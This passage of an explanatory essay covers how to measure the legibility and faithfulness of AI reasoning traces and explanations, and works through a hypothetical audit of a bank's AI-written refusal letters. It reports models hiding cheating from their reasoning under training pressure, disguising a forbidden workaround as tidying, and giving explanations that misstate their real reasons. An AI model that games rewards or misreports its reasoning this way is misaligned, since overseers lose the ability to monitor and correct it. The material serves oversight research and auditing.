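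Jose answers that illegible text could be worse than legible reasoning but still better than no reasoning. An earlier test in the paper sampled 100 traces for each of 100 questions and found very little overall relationship between legibility and correctness, although on many individual questions accuracy rose or fell as legibility increased. A more direct test would cut each trace off where it becomes unreadable and make the model answer from the text before that point. Nostalgebraist suspected that the unreadable parts of the Targon traces added little, but didn't run that test.

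*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar trouble reproducing illegible reasoning with open models, and limits to using a language model as the judge. Anyone measuring a model's traces should therefore report which company ran the model and check that its accuracy is normal, because the result may be due to a broken installation.

### What the developers publish

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains extensive tests of whether a reader can learn something specific from a trace. OpenAI calls this property monitorability and doesn't use a legibility scale.

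Astra performs a task, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, answers a question about what Astra did. The question may be whether a hint influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra took on a problem with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, or whether Astra cheated on a programming task. Sol sees only the reasoning trace, only the actions and final output, or everything. OpenAI then compares Sol's answers with the known facts.

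This is close to a key-fact test with a weaker model reader. The score, called g-mean², is the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is their product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

A reader that answers yes to everything scores 0 because its true negative rate is 0, and one that answers by flipping a coin scores 0.25.

When Sol could read only the trace, it did worse on Astra's traces than on GPT-5.6 Sol's at most trace lengths, and the gap narrowed as traces got longer. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter traces that leave out or weaken the evidence, including more that are empty or nearly empty. The information is mostly absent rather than buried, in the terms used for the bank's letters, so giving the reader more time wouldn't help.

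Some of the drop is related to wording. On programming tasks with a forbidden workaround, Astra tended to describe the workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing the rule. In a test with health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its trace looked independent of that opinion. This mismatch remained even in long traces. When Sol was given only actions and final outputs, it did better with Astra than with the older model, partly because Astra's final answers to the health questions mentioned the patient's opinion more often.

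Sol, the older of the two models being compared, is also the reader. If Sol finds its own kind of writing easier to interpret, that could account for part of Astra's lower score. Using a third model as the reader would show how much.

Astra can also solve harder mathematics problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out its reasoning. In tests with no written reasoning, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon expresses the difficulty of the problems a model can solve as the time they take people. More of the reasoning a reader might want could therefore be missing from Astra's text. Emmons and colleagues chose difficult tasks to avoid this problem, but a task that forced a 2025 model to write out its steps may not force Astra to.

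Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for *Claude Fable 5* and Claude Mythos 5 describes the reasoning text of Mythos 5 as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. The description is a useful warning, but it doesn't measure how much longer the text takes to follow. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that the share of cheating a model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during a small training run that penalized what the model wrote there.

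These results can't be put on the same scale as the autorater's, but they suggest that near-perfect legibility scores from 2025 are a poor guide to the legibility of 2026 models.

### News articles rewritten by a model

Most people read a model's finished prose, not its reasoning. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) compared news articles by people with rewrites by GPT-5.6 Terra. They took ten articles from each of 50 journalists and told the model to cover the same facts in its own words. The model refused to rewrite four articles, which left 496 pairs.

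Cekini and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa to predict how long people look at each word, using eye-tracking records of people reading *Guardian* articles, an Agatha Christie novel and short encyclopedia texts. They then added up its predictions for each article, without having anyone read the pairs for the study.

| | Human article | Model rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 511 | 496 |
| Characters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 |
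| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted total time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |

The rewrites used longer and rarer words, which should slow readers down, but each word was easier to predict from the words before it, which should speed them up. Overall, predicted reading time rose by 3.5 milliseconds per word. Because the rewrites were slightly shorter, the predicted total still fell by 1.5 seconds out of two minutes. The more the model shortened an article, the more the predicted time per word tended to rise.

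These differences are small compared with the 12 milliseconds per word that native speakers saved when professional editors simplified *Guardian* paragraphs. The predictions are also off by an average of 15 to 16 milliseconds per word on texts the predictor hadn't seen. Averaging over 496 pairs removes most of the random error, so the 3.5 milliseconds could still be real. But it doesn't remove a consistent error, such as giving too much weight to long words, and the predictor learned only from writing by people. Cekini and colleagues say studies with human readers are needed to confirm the result.

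The extra 0.3 characters per word raise the predicted reading time per word by only 1.5%, but would by themselves raise the Coleman-Liau readability score by about 1.8 school grades. The Coleman-Liau formula adds 0.0588 of a grade for each extra letter per 100 words.

The comparison also depends on the rewrites containing the same facts. Cekini and colleagues asked for this in the prompt but used the model's output unchanged. If the model dropped a detail, the shorter reading time would partly reflect having less to read. A few questions about key facts in each article would check this and show whether readers took in the same amount.

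### One-sentence summaries of scientific papers

Model-written summaries did worse in a study that used readability formulas. Bibliographies in review articles sometimes include a sentence explaining why a paper matters. *Not too long do read* (Lyu and Ke, 2025) collected 35,626 of these human-written summaries, mostly from biology and medicine, and had five open models summarize the same papers' abstracts. The models were given five examples and the length of the human summary to match.

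All five models' summaries scored as harder to read than the human ones on all seven readability formulas that Lyu and Ke applied. The table shows three of the seven.

| Text | Words per sentence | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Fog index | Dale-Chall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human summary | 22.2 | 15.3 | 18.8 | 13.1 |
| Original abstract | 26.0 | 16.2 | 19.8 | 13.7 |
| Llama 4 | 33.2 | 18.1 | 21.8 | 13.5 |
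| Gemma 3 | 28.3 | 19.2 | 23.5 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.2 | 19.7 | 23.9 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3 | 24.6 | 22.9 | 27.3 | 15.9 |
| GPT-OSS | 37.9 | 23.8 | 27.8 | 15.8 |

The models' summaries also scored as harder than the original abstracts on every formula, except that Llama 4's summaries scored slightly easier on Dale-Chall. Lyu and Ke report the result without this exception.

GPT-OSS's summaries score 8.5 grades higher than the human ones on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, largely because their sentences are longer. The formula adds 0.39 of a grade for each extra word per sentence, so GPT-OSS's 15.7 extra words account for 6.1 of those grades. For DeepSeek-R1, longer sentences account for only about 1.5 of 4.4 grades, and longer words account for the rest. Lyu and Ke suspect that the models rely too much on technical jargon. Their count of named entities, such as people, places and organizations,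 gives this little support, because summaries from four of the five models had fewer per 100 words than the human summaries did. The count doesn't settle the question, though, because jargon isn't the same as names.

Qwen3's summaries averaged 153 words with a standard deviation of about 1,800, so a few of them must have run to thousands of words. Such failures can distort an average grade, so medians would have been safer. Lyu and Ke also turned off the reasoning step in the three models that had one, to save time.

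The models were not told to write simply, so the summaries are better evidence of how these models write by default than of how clearly they can write. When Guidroz and colleagues told Gemini to simplify difficult passages, the share of questions that people answered correctly rose by about four percentage points.

Length may matter more to a reader than the grades. At 238 words per minute, a human summary of 25 words takes about six seconds to read and a GPT-OSS summary of 62 words takes about 16. But the longer summary may contain more information, since it has roughly four named entities on average, compared with one or two in the human summary. To measure how much more time readers need to find the same facts in the longer summary, Lyu and Ke would have needed to time people finding facts that both summaries contain.

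## Using the measures to audit AI explanations

Suppose the bank uses an AI system to decide on overdraft requests and to write each applicant a letter explaining the decision. The system refuses one customer's request for a £1,000 overdraft and explains why in a 900-word letter. The regulator wants to know whether customers can understand letters like this one, so it hires an auditor independent of both the bank and the system's developer. The figures in this example are invented.

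### One letter from start to finish

The auditor starts with the system's log rather than the letter. The log lists the files the system opened, the figures it calculated, the lending rule it applied and any checks by employees. From it, the auditor picks eight facts the customer would need to understand or contest the refusal, and writes a question about each. Each question has four possible answers plus the option "not stated in the letter".

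Wrong answers can also show whether someone misunderstood the relevant passage or never found it. In the questions that Agrawal and Carpuat used, one wrong option is always a plausible misreading of that passage, and another is unrelated to it. People chose the misreading 6.1% of the time with the original articles and 9.4% of the time with ChatGPT's rewrites. An auditor can write options the same way when testing customers.

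A writer who hasn't seen the questions then produces a plain version of the letter. A few people with no time limit answer all eight questions from both versions, which confirms that both contain all eight facts.

For the timed test, the auditor recruits 400 people and gives each person one version, one question and 60 seconds, so 25 people answer each question from each version. At the average of $15 an hour that Agrawal and Carpuat paid, two minutes of each person's time would cost about $200 in total. Writing and checking the questions would probably cost more. A separate group answers without seeing any letter and gets 25% right. A small language model also answers each question 25 times from each version, with different amounts and dates each time.

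| What the question asks | People, original | People, plain | Model, original | Model, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much the customer asked for | 22 | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| Where the income figure came from | 7 | 19 | 11 | 22 |
| Which months of deposits it covers | 9 | 17 | 10 | 20 |
| Which lending rule the system applied | 8 | 18 | 12 | 23 |
| Whether an employee reviewed the decision | 6 | 18 | 24 | 25 |
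| How a missed phone bill affected the result | 12 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Which documents would reopen the case | 14 | 19 | 21 | 23 |
| When the deadline for an appeal is | 18 | 17 | 24 | 24 |
| Total out of 200 | 96 | 144 | 140 | 176 |

People got 48% right with the original and 72% with the plain version, a difference of 24 percentage points. Corrected for the 25% who were right without a letter, the scores are 0.31 and 0.63. The standard error of the difference is

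$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.52}{200} + \frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{200}} \approx 0.047$$

or about 4.7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 33 points.

The model also did better with the plain version, but its results didn't show one of the letter's worst faults, the placement of the sentence about employee review in the last paragraph. Most people ran out of time before they reached that sentence, while the model processed the whole letter and nearly always found it.

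The auditor asks about facts, and never whether the refusal seems justified, because a persuasive letter can win agreement without informing anyone.

### Why the interval is too narrow

The 200 answers for each version are about the same eight facts, but the calculation treats each answer as if it were about a different one. The plain version helped a lot with some facts (48 points on the source of the income figure) and not at all with others (−4 points on the deadline). With eight other facts, the average could have been quite different.

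To allow for this, the auditor can calculate the gap for each question and treat the eight gaps as the data. Their standard deviation is about 21 points, so the standard error of their average is 21/√8, or about 7.4 points. With only eight values, a 95% interval must also extend 2.36 standard errors either way instead of 1.96. The interval now runs from about 6 to 42 points.

That could change the verdict. If the regulator had said beforehand that it would fail any letter with a gap clearly above 10 points, this letter would fail on the narrow interval but not on the wide one.

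Recruiting more people wouldn't help much, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of about 5.9 points with these eight questions. Using forty questions, with five people per version of each, would reduce it to about 5.2 without any extra readers. Having each person answer several questions has the same problem, because a careful reader tends to get all of them right.

The narrow interval is right for a claim about these eight facts only. A claim about everything a customer might want to know from the letter needs the wide interval, and a claim about the system's letters in general needs a sample of letters. In Agrawal and Carpuat's experiment, the ranking of the 11 versions became stable only with about 40 passages and 120 questions.

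### Choosing which letters to test on people

If the system writes 1,000 letters a month, testing all of them this way would take 400,000 people. A small model could answer questions about every letter, and the auditor could use its results to choose which ones people should read. The logs all have the same format, so one set of templates can supply the questions. The auditor then needs plain versions of only the letters that go to people.

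Suppose 100 of the 1,000 letters are hard for people, and the model does badly on 160 letters, including 70 of those 100. The auditor can test only 60 letters on people. A random 60 would contain about six hard ones. If the auditor instead takes 30 at random from the 160 and 30 from the other 840, the sample will contain about 14 hard ones, 13 of them from the 160.

The 30 letters that the model handled easily are worth the expense, because testing them is the only way to find hard letters the model misses. They are also needed to estimate how many letters are hard overall. Without weighting, 14 hard letters out of 60 would give an estimate of 23%. But each tested letter from the 160 represents about 5.3 letters, and each one from the 840 represents 28. With those weights, the estimate is about 97 hard letters in 1,000, close to the true figure.

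Screening suits what small models have managed so far. The model in Agrawal and Carpuat's experiment ranked very different versions much as people did but couldn't separate similar ones, so auditors should use a small model to find the worst letters and leave close comparisons to people. An autorater for legibility would be less useful here because it has given recent models' text nearly perfect scores, so the auditor would have little to sort by.

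### Facts that the letter leaves out

Many automatic tests of summaries take their questions from the summary and look for the answers in the original document. These tests can reveal false statements but not omissions, because the questions cover only facts in the summary. Agrawal and Carpuat tried one such method, QAFactEval, on simplified articles. Its scores had a correlation of at most 0.395 with how well people answered questions about the originals.

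An auditor who took the questions from the bank's letter would have the same problem. If the letter didn't mention that the system had estimated the customer's income, the auditor wouldn't think to ask about it. Taking the questions from the log avoids this. When a fact is in the log but not in the letter, the auditor reports an omission and leaves the fact out of the timed comparison, since readers couldn't find it however long they had.

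The option "the letter doesn't say" helps find omissions but doesn't prove them. In Agrawal and Carpuat's experiment, people marked 12 to 14% of the questions about the human-written texts as unanswerable, although the texts contained the answers. Most of those questions required complicated inferences. The auditor therefore has to check each suspected omission against the letter.

A harder problem is that the bank keeps the log, and if the log is incomplete, the questions will be too. The auditor can partly get around this by submitting made-up applications, because the auditor then knows exactly what each application contained and can see the result.

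### Facts that are hard in any wording

About half the people in the example misjudged how the missed phone bill affected the result, whichever version they read. Of 25 people, 12 answered correctly with the original, compared with 13 with the plain version, which suggests that the writing isn't the main problem. An auditor who tested only the original would blame the writing. The lending rule itself may be complicated. For example, it might count a missed bill only if the account is less than two years old and the customer has another debt, and no letter could make that as simple as a deadline.

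The comparison depends on the quality of the plain version. If it is clumsily written, the gap would be too small and the bank's letter would look better than it is. The gap could also be too large, if the writer simplified the lending rule by dropping a condition. Having two people write plain versions independently would show how much the result depends on the writer, and the untimed readers should notice a missing condition.

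Customers can be poorly informed even when the gap is small. Here, half of them still don't know whether paying the phone bill would help. If even a skilled writer can't explain the rule in a minute, the bank may need to simplify it or give customers someone to ask. The auditor should therefore report both scores as well as the difference.

### Clear letters that misdescribe the decision

The letter might state clearly that the system refused the customer because her income was too low, when the system would have accepted the same income from someone with a different postcode. The log may not reveal this. It records that the system calculated an income and cited a lending rule, but a language model can cite a rule that didn't influence its decision. Readers could then answer every question correctly and still be wrong about why the customer was refused.

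Counterfactual simulatability measures whether an explanation helps people predict what the system would do with a different input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to explanations that language models write in ordinary prose. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

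A factually correct explanation can fail the test. GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. That explanation implies that pork belly would be hard to find there too, but when asked, GPT-4 answered that it wasn't.

Chen and colleagues had a language model write new questions related to each explanation. People then decided what answer, if any, the explanation implied. Let $C^*$ be the set of questions for which it implied one, $h(x')$ the answer a person inferred for question $x'$, and $o(x')$ the model's actual answer. Precision is the share of these questions on which the two agree:

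$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = o(x')\right]$$

On yes-or-no questions, precision was between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 50% for random guessing. As a check, the researchers made a model defend the answer it hadn't chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. Precision was almost uncorrelated (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations. So asking customers whether the bank's letter sounds reasonable wouldn't show whether it describes the system correctly.

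Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, so some of that 80% may come from common sense. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added this comparison. Their score, normalized simulatability gain, is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the predictions with or without the explanation. This is the chance correction for reading tests, with accuracy without the explanation in place of $c$. If predictions improve from 70% to 80%, the explanation has removed a third of the errors, and NSG is 0.33.

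The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. It used 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them from real data on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The cases in most pairs differed in one or two details, such as a patient's age. Five models, some of them also among the 18, made the predictions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 4 to 11 points, for an NSG of 0.11 to 0.37. But 5% to 15% of explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the new case wrong.

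In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues used only models as predictors. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested people, and found that explanations helped both people and models predict answers. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the new questions and who made the predictions.

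*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) checked explanations by experiment. In one case, the model Gemma wrongly described the range of a short random-number function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". To test whether the names had misled it, the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", and the number of responses with the error fell from 26 of 30 to 1 of 30. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such edits, costs about $1 to $2.

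Their results on models' own explanations are less encouraging than those of Mayne and colleagues. Explanations from models without special training didn't improve predictions, and training models to explain themselves had mixed effects. Three tools that read a model's internal activity didn't improve predictions either. For now, an auditor would learn more by changing the inputs than by using those tools.

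In the bank's case, the auditor could resubmit the customer's application with monthly deposits of £1,900 instead of £1,400, and then with a different postcode. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that the same model can give different outputs to the same input, so the auditor should submit each version perhaps 30 times. One group of people predicts the results from the original decision alone, and another group also reads the letter before predicting. Suppose the letter leads people to expect higher deposits to get the overdraft approved, but the system still refuses it 28 times out of 30. The letter is then wrong about the system, even if customers understand it easily.

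The letter could also include a testable claim, such as "we would have approved this with monthly deposits above £1,700". *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests explanations of this kind. A model proposes a change to the input, and the researchers check whether the change reverses the model's answer.

A letter can help people predict the system's decisions without giving the true cause. If customers in some postcodes mostly have low incomes, people who read a letter about income will predict the decisions well even if the system relies on the postcode. The auditor has to include cases that separate income from postcode, such as a customer with a high income in a poor area. The method also works best for decisions with only a few possible outcomes. As *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out, an explanation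 may let a reader predict that a news summary will mention the main event, but not predict its wording.

### Training against the measure

Once the developer knows the eight questions, it can train the system to answer them in the first paragraph of every letter and leave the rest as obscure as before. Customers would benefit from those eight facts, but the score would no longer be a good measure of how clear the rest of the letter is.

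Even without training, picking the highest-scoring text exaggerates the improvement. Suppose the developer generates 100 versions of a letter and keeps the one with the best score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the winner will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Let $r$ be the correlation between the score and what customers actually learn. In the simplest case, where both follow bell curves, the expected real improvement is

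$$r \times 2.5 \text{ standard deviations}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, half of the apparent gain is real. Customers still get a better letter, though not as good as its score suggests.

Training can do more damage, because it can change $r$. A correlation measured on ordinary letters may not hold for letters from a model that has learned to raise the score, and it can even reverse.

Something like this happened at Google, according to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning the reward without doing the task properly. Google's safety report, in the passage that Cheng quotes, gives figures for this small run, which wasn't part of any production model:

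| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms for shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions suggest that shortcut-taking grew by about a quarter during the run, but someone who monitored it by looking for open discussion of shortcuts would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If 26% is a fair estimate of the growth, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. On that estimate, the number taken silently rose from about 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. That fall is too small to explain the drop in open discussion, so the model evidently also used fewer shortcut terms when it did mention shortcuts.

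After Google stopped the penalty process from seeing the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This was only one small run, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. Dragan and Popa present the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Such accidents may not be rare. A forum post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, accuses another developer of the same mistake.

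A legibility score could go wrong in a similar way, although the penalty targeted what the reasoning mentioned rather than how hard it was to read. Emmons and colleagues identify a loophole in their own scale. On multiple-choice questions, a trace gets full marks for coverage if it includes a statement that the model guessed at random. A model under pressure to score well could reason badly and then add such a statement. They suggest checking that these statements are rare.

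Training on people's preferences may also make a model's explanations less useful for catching its errors. Zhu and colleagues examined the small model Tulu3.1-8B's wrong answers to grade-school maths problems at different stages of its training. Of the wrong answers that had looked right without an explanation, judges who saw the explanation caught 72% before preference training and 60% after. The model also became more accurate, so its remaining errors may just have been harder to catch.

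Training for clarity can still be useful. Chen and colleagues suggest rewarding models directly for explanations that let another model predict their behavior, and training against a small checker has kept maths solutions checkable for people. In that experiment, however, people who took no part in the training judged the results. A developer that relied on the small checker alone would not have known whether people could follow the solutions.

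The bank's auditor can keep the same separation. The developer may use any small model and any practice questions to improve the letters. For each audit, the auditor draws new questions from new logs, uses a small model from a different family and recruits people who haven't seen the letters. If the system scores 90% on the published questions and 50% on equally difficult new ones, it has overfitted to the published ones. The auditor can also repeat the experiments with altered applications. However well written a letter is, it passes these only if its reasons match what the system does.
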